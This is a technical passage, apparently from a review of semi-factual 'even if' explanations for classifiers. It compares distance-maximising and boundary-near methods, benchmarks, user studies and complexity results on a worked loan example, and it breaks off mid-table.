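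That rule looks for a second feature that explains why the prediction stays the same. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a $20,000 loan. He could have asked for $65,000 and still been approved, and the fuller explanation adds that his credit score makes this possible. The method moves from the query to each candidate in small steps and tracks how much every feature contributes to the prediction. It prefers candidates where the key feature's support for the prediction weakens while another feature's support grows. Aryal and Keane report that this pattern appears in 89% of about 10,000 good semi-factuals from other methods, and that people preferred the fuller explanations. The pattern depends on the model and on how contributions are measured. In the loan model, for example, raising income from 3 to 6.3 leaves the contribution of savings to the score unchanged at 16.

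The 2026 paper also revises the earlier survey's assumption that a semi-factual must hold with other things equal. It suggests that semi-factuals, unlike counterfactuals, invite people to think about other factors. Both claims can be right, since the statement about Mark is true only if his credit score stays at 550, and hearing it makes him wonder what else matters.

### Features that settle the decision

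A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Artelt and colleagues list the smallest such set, the minimum sufficient reason, as one way to formalise semi-factuals. It supports the very strong "even if" statement that the prediction would have been the same even if every feature outside the set had been different.

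Case D's savings of 1 are a sufficient reason for refusal on their own, because even the maximum income of 10 gives a score of −1. The query's refusal is guaranteed only by its two values together, since savings of 4 with a high enough income lead to approval, as does an income of 3 with high enough savings. D therefore misleads the applicant at (3, 4), who could be approved with a higher income even though someone with savings of 1 could not.

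A sufficient reason requires every combination of the remaining features to keep the prediction, whereas a maximum change needs only one combination of values that keeps it. In the hiring model, full-time work is sufficient on its own for the applicant who wants a full-time, on-site job at a high salary, because the model rejects only part-time applicants. The maximum change reverses even that feature and still keeps the prediction. If k of n binary features are sufficient, reversing the other n − k cannot change the prediction, so the maximum change is at least n − k. It can be larger, as it is here, only if the effects of some changes cancel out.

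Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connect sufficient reasons to the search for an adversarial example, which they define as the nearest input with a different prediction. They prove that any minimal set of values that guarantees a prediction conflicts with any minimal set that rules it out. In the loan model, savings of 1 guarantee refusal and savings of 9 guarantee approval, and no applicant can have both. From a complete list of the sets that guarantee a prediction, a program can work out all the sets that rule it out. It then builds the adversarial example by taking the one of these closest to the query and copying the query's values for the remaining features.

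Kenny and Huang (2023) warn against confusing sufficient reasons with semi-factuals in *The Utility of "Even if…" Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*. A list of sufficient features does not determine which changed input to show the user. If the sufficient features are also the only ones a person can act on, holding them fixed leaves nothing useful to change. For D, the list shows that income is free to vary, and the largest increase is easy to find, but with more features someone still has to choose the example.

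### Favourable decisions

Kenny and Huang question the habit of using semi-factuals to explain refusals. A refused applicant learns little from a change that would not have helped, and may feel that nothing would help. But an approved applicant can use a semi-factual to get a better deal, for example by learning that the bank would accept half the down payment. Kenny and Huang add that banks have little reason to volunteer this, since larger down payments reduce their risk. In their user study, people who had received a loan found semi-factuals more useful than counterfactuals.

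The method replaces distance with gain, which is how much a change benefits the person who makes it. For example, the approved applicant G, at (7, 5), wants to spend some savings. At an income of 7, the model approves savings of at least 3.5, so G can spend up to 1.5 and still get the loan. This maximum exists because the model approves scores of exactly 0. The plain argmax over the square would instead return (0, 10), at a distance of 8.6, which shows only that G would get the loan even with no income and twice the savings.

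In full, the method chooses m suggestions at once:

maximise (1/m) · sum of f(gain, plausibility) + γ · diversity

The function f combines the gain and plausibility of each suggestion, and γ sets how much the suggestions should differ from one another. A robustness condition keeps each suggestion away from the decision boundary. If everyone within 0.2 of the suggested point must also get the loan, the score must be at least 1, which limits G to 1.25.

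Gain also accounts for the effects of a change. Suppose G wants to work less, and each point of income lost also lowers savings by half a point. If savings stayed at 5, income could fall to 5 without G losing the loan. Because savings fall too, income can fall only to 5.8, which leaves savings of 4.4 and a score of exactly 0. A method that ignored this effect would allow the cut to 5, and G would lose the loan.

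This approach requires someone to define gain for each person, because a shorter working week benefits a parent who wants time at home but hurts someone who needs the hours. The lender must also know which changes cause which others.

### Alterfactuals

Goodman pointed out that a semi-factual denies a connection. This can be either because a feature matters but changes too little to affect the result, or because it doesn't matter at all. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) designed a separate kind of example, the alterfactual, for the second case. It changes irrelevant features as much as possible, to support statements such as "no matter what your skin colour is, the decision would be the same". A counterfactual about income cannot show that skin colour is irrelevant, as Wachter and colleagues warned in the case of race.

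The formal definition keeps the argmax and adds a condition. With B for the decision boundary:

maximise d(q, x) over all x with h(x) = h(q) and d(x, B) = d(q, B)

The reasoning is that changing an irrelevant feature cannot move an input towards the boundary or away from it. But relevant features can also change without altering that distance, if their effects cancel out. In the loan example, the refused applicants who are as far from the boundary as q lie on a line parallel to it, and the farthest from q within the square is (8.33, 0), at a distance of 6.67. This alterfactual adds 5.33 to the applicant's income and removes all their savings, though both features are relevant.

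Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, acknowledge that an unchanged distance to the boundary does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, but found it a good indicator in practice. They trained a generative network to alter photographs of ankle boots and sneakers as much as possible. They estimated the distance by fitting a simpler classifier with a flat boundary to the values in a late layer of the original one. The prediction stayed the same for about 96% of the altered images. The network changed the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft, while counterfactuals added or removed the shaft. In their user study, alterfactuals gave people a better understanding of individual decisions than counterfactuals did. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) adapts the definition to text and requires only approximately the same distance.

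Irrelevance can also depend on the query. The 2022 study used an imaginary program that classifies a document as forged if it has at most 50 words, or if it has 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never matters. For a document of 300 words, the colour of the parchment doesn't matter either, so an alterfactual may change both the year and the colour. A user who concluded that colour is always irrelevant would misjudge a document of 100 words.

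Several of these proposals still have the form of the original formula:

| Proposal | What it searches | What it optimises | Argmax over single inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | binary inputs with the same prediction | number of features reversed | yes |
| Most Distant Neighbours | training cases with the same prediction | agreement plus change in a key feature | yes, with a score in place of distance |
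| Aryal and Keane, 2026 | plausible inputs with the same prediction | a large key change and small other changes | no, two aims and a set of answers |
| Minimum sufficient reason | sets of features | size of the set, as small as possible | no |
| Kenny and Huang | actions that keep a favourable prediction | gain, plausibility and diversity | only if the user wants one suggestion |
| Alterfactual | inputs with the same prediction and boundary distance | distance | yes |

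A rival family of methods gives up on maximum distance and looks for semi-factuals close to the decision boundary.

### The counterpart of an adversarial perturbation

When Poché and colleagues give the two formulas, they name the unrestricted version of the counterfactual search (adversarial perturbations) but not that of the semi-factual search. Two kinds of input from research on how classifiers fail may fit the unnamed version. This comparison is based on how these inputs are defined, not on any claim by the researchers who studied them.

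One way to define a semi-factual is to search every possible image for the farthest one with the same prediction. The linear classifier takes 150,528 values per image and has weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If the original image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the farthest possible image has a 0 wherever the original value is above one half and a 1 everywhere else. This is a high-contrast negative, at a distance of about 296 from the original. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, switching to the negative typically moves the score by about 3 points. Changing the prediction takes 10, so the negative usually gets the same class as the original. It looks nothing like the original, even though a change of size 2.58, too small to see, can be enough to alter the prediction.

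A real classifier's weights depend on what images show, so the classifier may put the negative in a different class. But about half of the negative's pixel values can still move in the direction that restores the original class, and shifting those by 3.4 grey levels would regain 10 points. The farthest image would then look almost the same as the negative.

Such images resemble the fooling images of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015). *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* showed that networks can assign unrecognisable images to familiar classes with very high confidence. In both cases, an image keeps or gains a label without showing the object, but the search for a fooling image needs no query and maximises the network's confidence instead of the distance from an original.

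The other candidate is the invariance-based adversarial example, in which the true class changes but the prediction stays the same, the reverse of a strict adversarial perturbation. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The change can be small. Case D's income and savings add up to exactly 10, so D defaults. Raising D's income by 0.1 gives (9.1, 1), an applicant who would repay, but the score is still −3.7 and the model refuses the loan.

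This input has the semi-factual's condition, an unchanged prediction, and the counterfactual's preference for small changes. In the report's notation, it solves

minimise d(q, x) over all x with h(x) = h(q) and y(x) ≠ y(q),

where y(x) is the ground-truth label. Without the condition on y, the problem would be trivial, because the nearest input with the same prediction is the query itself. A search for adversarial perturbations can do without the ground truth when the changes are small enough, but a search for invariance-based examples cannot, since their definition requires the true class to change.

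The reverse can also happen. Case C, at (6, 3), is closer to the true boundary than to the model's. The model refuses everyone within 0.9 of C, and a test with that radius would count this as perfect robustness, even though the applicant at (6.55, 3.55), 0.78 away, would repay and is wrongly refused. Training the model to keep its prediction over a larger radius would make it refuse more applicants who can repay.

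## Semi-factuals placed next to the decision boundary

The search for the farthest refused case gives the applicant at (3, 4) the misleading case D. An older approach would choose case E, at (4, 5), an applicant with slightly more income and savings who still didn't get the loan. In this approach, a semi-factual is a case that has the same prediction as the query and lies between the query and the decision boundary.

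In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) give the example of a friend who wants to convince you that you are too drunk to drive. Unless she knows of someone exactly like you who was over the limit, her best comparison is someone similar who was over it despite having drunk less or weighing more.

This is the *a fortiori* argument again, but the direction of improvement now comes from the decision boundary. The counterfactual shows which direction leads to approval, so nobody has to decide in advance that more income counts as an improvement.

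### Closeness and alignment

Poché and colleagues add two requirements to narrow the gap between their argmax formula and their figure, which puts the semi-factual in this position. Decision boundary closeness requires the semi-factual to be near the boundary, and they suggest measuring it by the distance from the semi-factual to its own nearest unlike neighbour. Counterfactual alignment requires the semi-factual to lie in the direction of the query's nearest unlike neighbour, which here is F. They give no formula for alignment, but one natural measure is the angle at the query between the directions to the semi-factual and to F.

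| Refused case | Distance from q | Distance to the boundary | Distance to its nearest approved case | Angle from the direction of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | 2.83 | 4.8 | 5.66 | 180° |
| B (2, 6) | 2.24 | 1 | 2.24 | 72° |
| C (6, 3) | 3.16 | 1 | 2.24 | 63° |
| D (9, 1) | 6.71 | 0.8 | 4.47 | 72° |
| E (4, 5) | 1.41 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0° |

D is nearer to the decision boundary than B or C, so closeness to the boundary does not rule it out. The suggested measure does not show this, because the records contain no approved applicant with a high income and low savings, and D's nearest approved case is therefore 4.47 away. Alignment does count against D. E is best on both closeness to the boundary and alignment, but worst on distance from the query, which is the criterion in the formula.

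### Using the counterfactual as a guide

KLEOR stands for Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval. The "knowledge" it does without is the hand-written utilities of Doyle and co-workers, which number ten for five features and two classes. KLEOR uses only the distance that the classifier already has. It comes in three variants, all guided by the nearest unlike neighbour, written n here:

- **Sim-Miss** returns the training case x that minimises d(x, n) among those with h(x) = h(q).
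- **Global-Sim** does the same, but only among cases with d(q, x) < d(q, n).
- **Attr-Sim** first counts, for each case, the features k on which |q_k − x_k| < |q_k − n_k|. It keeps the cases with the highest count and returns the one nearest to n.

With F as the guide, all three return E, which is 1.41 from F. The next nearest refused case, B, is 3 away.

Global-Sim corrects a fault in Sim-Miss that appears when a class occupies more than one region. Suppose the loan is subsidised, so the model also refuses anyone whose income and savings add up to more than 12. The records now include a refused applicant at (6, 6.5). Sim-Miss returns this applicant because they are 1.12 from F, closer to it than E is. But they are on the far side of the approved region, where applicants are refused for having too much money, so returning them does not help explain why the applicant at (3, 4) is too poor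 for the loan. Global-Sim rejects them because they are 3.91 from the query, farther than F, which is 2.83 away.

Attr-Sim is for data with many features, where closeness on some can hide a large difference on another. Its condition can accept a numerical value that is close to the query's but on the side away from the guide's, although Cummins and Bridge state that it places each numerical value between the two. For example, B's income of 2 passes because it is within 2 points of the query's 3, even though it is not between 3 and the guide's 5.

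The guide, which is the query's nearest unlike neighbour, can also lie inside the query's own region. Cummins and Bridge classify each query by a vote of its three nearest cases, so one of the three may belong to the losing class. That case then becomes the guide, and a case next to it may not be near the boundary. To avoid this, they require the guide to be farther from the query's nearest same-class case than the query is.

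This works if the nearest same-class case lies behind the query, as it does in their diagrams. In the loan example, that case is E, which lies in front of the query. F is exactly as far from E as the query is, so F fails the strict inequality and the guide becomes H, at (3, 8). All three variants then return B, which has two more points of savings than the query but one less of income. Comparing predicted classes instead of recorded ones would usually be a simpler fix, because the vote that outweighs a stray case at the query will often outweigh that case at its own position too.

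Poché and colleagues fit KLEOR into their argmax formula by replacing distance with similarity to the nearest unlike neighbour. The "farthest" case is then the one closest to the counterfactual, regardless of its distance from the query.

### When the semi-factual is the nearest neighbour

E is also the refused case closest to the query, so a lender who wanted to show an ordinary similar case would choose it too. Here the semi-factual adds only the words "even with". The two choices differ for the applicant in case A, where the nearest refused case is B but Sim-Miss with F as the guide returns E.

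A workshop paper by Aryal and Keane, *Testing Most Distant Neighbor (MDN) Variants for Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, can be used to estimate how often they nearly coincide in real data. It measures the share of a dataset that lies closer to the query than the semi-factual does. A share near zero means the semi-factual is one of the query's closest neighbours.

| Dataset | Most Distant Neighbours | Local-region method | Sim-Miss |
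|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 17.1% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Blood alcohol | 12.5% | 21.5% | 11.7% |
| Credit card default | 18.8% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Diabetes | 38.7% | 52.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit | 28.5% | 39.8% | 4.5% |
| HELOC | 33.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| Lending Club | 62.7% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Sim-Miss usually stays close to the query, but it doesn't always return the nearest neighbour. On Lending Club, about 0.3% of the 39,239 loans, or about 118, are closer to the query than its answer. Most Distant Neighbours looks for a large difference on one feature and agreement on the others. Its answers are less distant than its name suggests. On Adult Income, about 83% of the people in the data are farther from the query than its answer, although some of them have the other prediction.

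When KLEOR finds no suitable case, it is designed to fall back on the nearest neighbour of the same class. In tests by Cummins and Bridge, this happened for 20% of queries with Sim-Miss, 24% with Attr-Sim and 41% with Global-Sim.

A case chosen for being close to the boundary is also more likely to be mislabelled or badly measured. Cummins and Bridge point out that such cases tend to lie at the edges of their class, which is why programs that clean data delete cases there. For Global-Sim and Attr-Sim, they suggest a compromise of taking an eligible case at a medium distance from the guide instead of the nearest one.

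### A local model of the boundary

Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, look for the boundary without a counterfactual. Their method takes the cases around the query and fits a logistic regression to them, which gives a straight boundary that approximates the real one nearby. Among the neighbours with the query's class, it returns the one whose probability of belonging to that class is lowest:

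SF(q) = argmin of LR(x) over the candidate neighbours x

Here LR(x) is the probability from the local regression. The regression also shows how differences in each feature affect the prediction, which helps users who lack the knowledge to see on their own why the chosen case is relevant.

The loan model is linear, so an accurate local regression would rank the refused cases by their scores, with E first at −3 and D second at −4. If E were missing from the records, the method would return D, while Sim-Miss would return B. The formula selects for closeness to the boundary and does not account for alignment, so only the choice of candidates excludes distant cases like D.

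That choice offers little protection in small datasets. In the benchmarks, Aryal and Keane fitted each regression to at least 200 cases from each class. The diabetes dataset has only 392 cases, so at least one class has fewer than 200, and the "local" region had to include all of them. This may explain why the method's answers were farthest from the query in the two smallest datasets, diabetes and German Credit.

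### Stopping on the way to a counterfactual

The methods so far choose among real cases. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, instead construct a semi-factual with a method called PIECE, which changes the query step by step and stops just before the prediction changes. They took the idea from people's habit of imagining alternatives by replacing what was exceptional with what is normal. For example, when told that a man died in a crash on an unusual route home, people tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route.

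PIECE does this to the values in an image network's last hidden layer:

1. Choose the counterfactual class. If the network has misclassified the image, this is the correct class. Otherwise, move the image away from its current class and take the first new prediction.
2. For each value in the layer, work out how likely it would be among training images that the network puts in the counterfactual class. A value with a probability below 5% is exceptional.
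3. Starting with the least likely value, replace exceptional values with the average for the counterfactual class, provided that the change brings that class closer.
4. For a semi-factual, stop before the prediction changes. For a counterfactual, make all the replacements.
5. Use a generative model to find an image that gives the network these hidden values.

Step 2 needs a special kind of distribution because many hidden values are exactly zero. With θ for the probability that a value is above zero and f for the distribution of its positive values, the model is

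p(x) = 1 − θ if x = 0, and θ · f(x) if x > 0.

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the network recognises a handwritten 9. In the semi-factual, the loop is open at the top so that the digit looks more like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

A simplified version works for the loan. The three approved cases have an average income of 5 and average savings of 6.33. Suppose both of the query's values count as exceptional, savings more than income. Raising savings to 6.33 gives (3, 6.33), which scores −0.67 and is still a refusal. Raising income to 5 as well brings the score to 5.33, which is an approval. The semi-factual is therefore (3, 6.33), from which the applicant learns that savings of 6.33 would not have been enough on their own.

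The result depends on the order of the changes. Starting with income gives (5, 4) instead, which is 0.8 from the boundary rather than 0.13. Since each step replaces a whole value, a point "just before the boundary" can still be some distance from it. If the first replacement changes the prediction, the only point left to show is the query itself.

Generating the image requires a second model, which has the drawbacks described earlier. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), an earlier version of PIECE avoided the second model by returning the training case closest to the altered query. For (3, 6.33), that case is B.

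Kenny and Keane see an advantage in stopping early, because a semi-factual then needs fewer changes than a counterfactual and is easier to understand. In their loan example, a refused customer would still have been refused a *slightly* smaller loan. In the 2026 paper by Aryal and Keane, a customer who asked for $70,000 would have been refused even $10,000. Keane is an author of both papers, and the examples show how much the idea of a good semi-factual has changed. Yet Aryal and Keane's survey reports that Kenny and Keane's semi-factuals also did well on distance, lying farther from the query than those of other methods that alter the input.

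### Where the farthest and the nearest meet

The two ideas of a semi-factual agree when the search set is a straight path that crosses the boundary once. Let c be a counterfactual, and let the path be

x(t) = q + t · (c − q), with t from 0 to 1.

Suppose the prediction changes once, at t*. Since the distance from q grows with t, the farthest input with the old prediction and the nearest input with the new one both lie at t* or arbitrarily close to it.

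On the path from the query to F, the decision changes at about (4.43, 5.43), 2.02 units from the query. If the lender records figures in steps of 0.1, the farthest refused applicant on this path is (4.4, 5.4) and the nearest approved one is (4.5, 5.5). The argmax formula is therefore right to maximize distance, but it returned D because its search set allowed every direction.

Choosing the direction brings the disagreement back. The query is 2 units from the boundary, so a path at an angle θ to the shortest one reaches the boundary after 2 / cos θ units:

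| Direction from the query | Angle | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Closest boundary point | 0° | 2 |
| Towards F | 8° | 2.02 |
| More savings only | 37° | 2.5 |
| More income only | 53° | 3.33 |
| Towards D | 80° | 11.2 (outside the square) |

Poché and colleagues want the semi-factual to be as far as possible from the query and also to lie towards the closest part of the boundary. These requirements conflict when the boundary is straight, because the path to the closest part is the shortest. Among the paths that lower neither feature, the one that raises only income allows the largest change before reaching the boundary. An applicant will probably learn more from "even with twice your income" than from a small rise in both income and savings.

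A path can also cross the boundary several times. Poché and colleagues mention this as a reason why a semi-factual and a counterfactual together may misrepresent the boundary. In the subsidised loan example, on the path from the query through F and beyond, the model refuses applicants up to (4.43, 5.43), approves them up to (5.5, 6.5), and refuses them again up to (9, 10). The nearest counterfactual on this path is 2.02 away and the farthest semi-factual is 8.49 away.

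"Even with an income of 9 and savings of 10, the model would have refused you" is then true. But anyone who hears it will assume that the model would also refuse everything in between. That assumption holds only if the semi-factual comes before the *first* crossing, so a program should move outwards from the query and stop there instead of maximising the distance. PIECE stops at the first change it finds, but it moves in jumps that can skip a narrow approved region. Checking more points along the path makes this less likely.

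### What the benchmarks reward

In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane compared five methods that return real cases: the three KLEOR variants, the local-region method and Most Distant Neighbours. They used every case in seven tabular datasets as a query and scored the returned cases on six measures.

| Measure | Better if | Which idea it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | larger | farthest |
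| Share of cases nearer to the query | larger | farthest |
| Most Distant Neighbours' own score | higher | farthest, on one feature |
| Distance to the nearest unlike neighbour | smaller | next to the boundary |
| Distance from the rest of the class | smaller | neither |
| Number of features changed | smaller | neither |

Most Distant Neighbours ranked first on the top three measures, and the KLEOR variants did better on the fourth, so each method did well on what it was built to optimise. Aryal and Keane recommend Most Distant Neighbours and the local-region method as baselines, but three of the six measures give higher scores for distance and only one for closeness to the boundary. The ranking reflects this imbalance and is little evidence about which approach gives better explanations.

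The last two measures are more informative because they favour neither side. Most Distant Neighbours came fourth on distance from the rest of the class, probably because it picks outliers. In three datasets, all the semi-factuals it picked differed from the query in at least three features.

The workshop paper tried to fix this with new scoring rules. One rule divides a case's score by the number of features on which it differs from the query. On Adult Income, this raised the share of answers with a single changed feature from 3% to 14%, but the average distance from the query fell from 0.39 to 0.27. On Lending Club, the share rose from 0.2% to 2.2% and the distance fell from 0.74 to 0.18. When the answer has to be a real case, it is hard to find one that is far from the query but differs from it in few features. Outside Adult Income, no method in the comparison found single-feature semi-factuals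 for more than about 6% of queries. Real counterfactuals also rarely differ from the query in only one or two features.

Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, then asked whether the best semi-factuals come from using counterfactuals as guides. They compared four methods they classed as guided, including PIECE and Attr-Sim, with four they classed as unguided, including Most Distant Neighbours and the local-region method. They tested the methods on the same seven datasets and scored them on five measures: distance from the query, plausibility, sparsity, robustness to small changes in the query, and "confusability".

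Guided methods were not consistently better than unguided ones, as the two kinds alternated in the ranking. Most Distant Neighbours, now with the sparser scoring rule, came first. C2C-VAE, a guided method that generates its examples, was second, and the local-region method was third.

This is good evidence that a method doesn't need a counterfactual, but weaker evidence about where a semi-factual should lie. The local-region method is classed as unguided, yet it looks for the case closest to the boundary. C2C-VAE, a guided method, goes only 20% of the way from the query to a counterfactual in its latent space. On the straight path to F, that would be (3.4, 4.4), well short of the boundary. DiCE is also classed as guided, though it normally generates counterfactuals. Aryal and Keane (2026) report that they made it produce semi-factuals by requesting the query's own class, which involves no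 counterfactual.

The new measure, confusability, also reverses an earlier preference. In 2023, being near the other class counted in a semi-factual's favour. Confusability compares a semi-factual's distance to the core of its own class with its distance to the core of the other class, and the score is worse if the other class is relatively close. Attr-Sim still did well, with the best score on HELOC and the second best, after Most Distant Neighbours, on three other datasets. Both methods return real cases, which seems to matter more here than whether a method aims for the boundary.

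Attr-Sim was weak on robustness, ranking last on most datasets. The loan example shows how this can happen to a guided method. For an applicant at (3, 5.9), the nearest approved case is F, and Sim-Miss returns E. For an applicant at (3, 6.1), the nearest approved case is H, and Sim-Miss returns B. A difference of 0.2 in savings moves the semi-factual by 2.24.

### What people find convincing

The earliest user tests compared marginal cases with nearest neighbours. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert in the study by Doyle and co-workers preferred the more marginal case in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. Although one expert and nine cases are a small basis, this supports the *a fortiori* argument, specifically the version that stays near the query, because the expert-written utilities fall again when a case becomes too remote.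 For the treatment of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, doctors wanted the utility of an age difference to fall especially fast.

Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, tested a bronchiolitis system with practitioners and found that its explanations made it more useful. Each explanation combined a past case with text about the case's relevant features and an estimate of the system's confidence. The result supports explaining recommendations, but it doesn't show how much the choice of case contributed.

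Cummins and Bridge compared the methods more directly by asking 30 staff and students of their department which of two past cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. The data were breathalyser readings and other details from 127 people in Dublin pubs. Sim-Miss beat the utility method 27 to 2, Attr-Sim beat it 22 to 6, and Global-Sim beat it 21 to 6. Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim tied at 14 each.

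Sixteen of the participants already knew the idea behind the research, but the other fourteen also preferred Sim-Miss to the utility method, by 13 to 1. Of all the user tests, this one most clearly favours placing the semi-factual near the counterfactual. Aryal and Keane understate the result in their survey, where they report that people found the KLEOR cases as good as the others. The utility method depends on hand-written utilities, and Cummins and Bridge caution that it may have lost because theirs were poor. They also left out every query for which a method had fallen back on the nearest neighbour, so the test doesn't show how convincing KLEOR is when it does so.

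Nugent and colleagues also tested their local-region method, and according to Aryal and Keane's survey, users were more satisfied with its cases than with nearest neighbours and had more confidence in them. This result again favours a marginal case over the most similar one. Aryal and Keane later wrote that this study and the one by Doyle and co-workers had design flaws.

The newest evidence is Aryal and Keane's 2026 computational test of informative semi-factuals, which name a second feature that keeps the prediction the same. On five datasets with about 38,000 queries, their method changed fewer features than the best answers from eight earlier methods, and its answers belonged more clearly to the query's class. On most datasets, its answers were also farther from the query and more plausible. These results favour a large change in one feature over a case next to the counterfactual, though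 two of the four measures, distance and sparsity, are close to what the method optimises.

Two user studies followed, each with 15 people who judged 32 loan decisions, half of them approvals. In the first, participants chose between a semi-factual alone and one with the second feature added, such as a fair credit score. They preferred the longer version in 69% of approvals and 80% of refusals. No version had an irrelevant reason added, so participants may partly have preferred having any extra reason, relevant or not.

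The second study gives more direct evidence about distance because it compared bare semi-factuals that changed the same feature by a large or a small amount. People chose the larger change in 69% of approvals and 81% of refusals. The larger changes also came with a stronger shift in influence from the changed feature to another one, so distance may not be the only cause of this preference.

Even if distance was the cause, the result fits both ideas. When only one feature changes and the model responds to it steadily, moving farther from the query also moves closer to the boundary. A refused income of 6 is both farther from the applicant at (3, 4) and nearer to approval than a refused income of 4. The two ideas favor different semi-factuals only when several features change at once, as in D and E. None of these studies asked people to choose between such a pair.

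## How hard each search is to carry out

A lender that searches only its eight past cases can check every one. For each case, a program computes the distance to the query, looks up the prediction, and records the nearest case so far with a different prediction and the farthest with the same one. A single pass finds both F, the native counterfactual, and D, the farthest refused case. With n cases and d features, the pass takes about n · d steps plus n predictions. A million cases with 100 features need 100 million steps, or about a second on an ordinary computer. The type of classifier affects only how long each prediction takes.

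A search program has to exploit the structure of the classifier because it can't check every possible input. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2^100 inputs, about 10^30, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. With continuous features there is no finite list to check. The search is much easier for some classifiers than for others.

### Yes-or-no versions of the two searches

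Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It usually works with yes-or-no questions, so the two searches become:

- Is there an input with a different prediction within distance k of the query?
- Is there an input with the same prediction at distance k or more?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues study the first question in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), and Alfano and colleagues study the second. A program that finds the nearest input can answer the first question for any k by comparing that input's distance with k, so if the question is hard, the search is too.

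A problem counts as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. When the features are binary, both questions are in NP, because checking a candidate takes one prediction and one distance calculation. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

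For example, suppose a classifier approves a museum's camera plan if every corridor has a camera in at least one of the rooms it connects. Each room is a yes-or-no feature. If the query is the plan with no cameras, its counterfactual is the approved plan with the fewest cameras. Finding that plan is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

A small neural network can apply this rule. For each corridor, let a and b each be 1 if the room at that end has a camera and 0 if not. A hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 1 if the corridor is unwatched and 0 otherwise, and the network approves the plan if the outputs of these units add up to 0. A fast way to find counterfactuals for every neural network would therefore solve vertex cover quickly. Barceló and colleagues also use vertex cover to prove that the search is NP-complete for neural networks.

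P ≠ NP is still unproved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the proof of an algebraic analogue in November 2026 but still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted its strong version, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

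The hardness results for counterfactuals and semi-factuals don't depend on either hypothesis. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up these searches in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### A greedy solution for linear models

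Some searches over all inputs are easy. Suppose the lender replaces its form with five yes-or-no questions and still approves scores of at least 0. The applicant again scores −10, and each change of answer would add or remove a fixed number of points:

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points gained by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home? | no | 7 |
| Has other debts? | yes | 6 |
| Has a permanent job? | no | 5 |
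| Has a guarantor? | no | 4 |
| Already banks with the lender? | yes | −3 |

To find the counterfactual, the program makes the most valuable changes first. Owning a home brings the score to −3 and clearing the debts brings it to 3, so two changes are enough. One change isn't enough, because the best one gains only 7 points. In general, no set of k changes gains more than the k most valuable ones, so this greedy method always finds the smallest number of changes.

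To find the semi-factual, the program makes the least valuable changes first. Leaving the bank lowers the score to −13, a guarantor raises it to −9, and a permanent job raises it to −4. A fourth change would bring the score to at least 2, so the farthest refused applicant differs on three answers.

Alfano and colleagues describe this second search as a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Knapsack is NP-hard in general but easy here because every change counts equally. The counterfactual search also becomes a knapsack problem if changes take different amounts of effort. Suppose a guarantor takes 3 units of effort, a job 4, clearing the debts 6 and a home 8. A program that starts with the changes that gain the most points per unit of effort picks the guarantor and the job, which together fall one point short, so it adds the debts for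 a total effort of 13. The guarantor and the debts alone would have gained the 10 points needed for an effort of 9.

The two searches are also more closely related than they seem. Take the applicant who gives the opposite answer to every question. This applicant scores 9 and gets the loan. The more answers someone changes from the query's, the fewer separate them from the opposite applicant. The query's semi-factual is therefore the opposite applicant's counterfactual. (If the model refused the opposite applicant too, that applicant would be the semi-factual.)

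For any classifier with two classes and yes-or-no features, you can find semi-factuals by running a counterfactual search from the opposite input. So if the counterfactual search is easy in this setting, the semi-factual search is too. Alfano and colleagues saw no natural way to turn one search into the other, but in their hiring model this method gives exactly the two semi-factuals they report. Taking the counterfactual of a counterfactual doesn't work.

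The guarantee does not hold for continuous features. For a linear model, the nearest approved applicant to the query can be found by projection, but the farthest refused applicant tends to lie at a corner of the box of permitted values. With 100 features, the box has about 10^30 corners, and finding the farthest point in a region with flat sides is NP-hard in general.

### Results by type of classifier

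Artelt and colleagues collect the known results. The table adds one that follows from the museum example, for the farthest search with ensembles (models that combine the votes of several others). Features are yes-or-no unless the table names a distance. "Beyond NP" means complete for a class that researchers believe is larger than NP.

| Classifier | Nearest input, different prediction | Farthest input, same prediction | Smallest sufficient reason |
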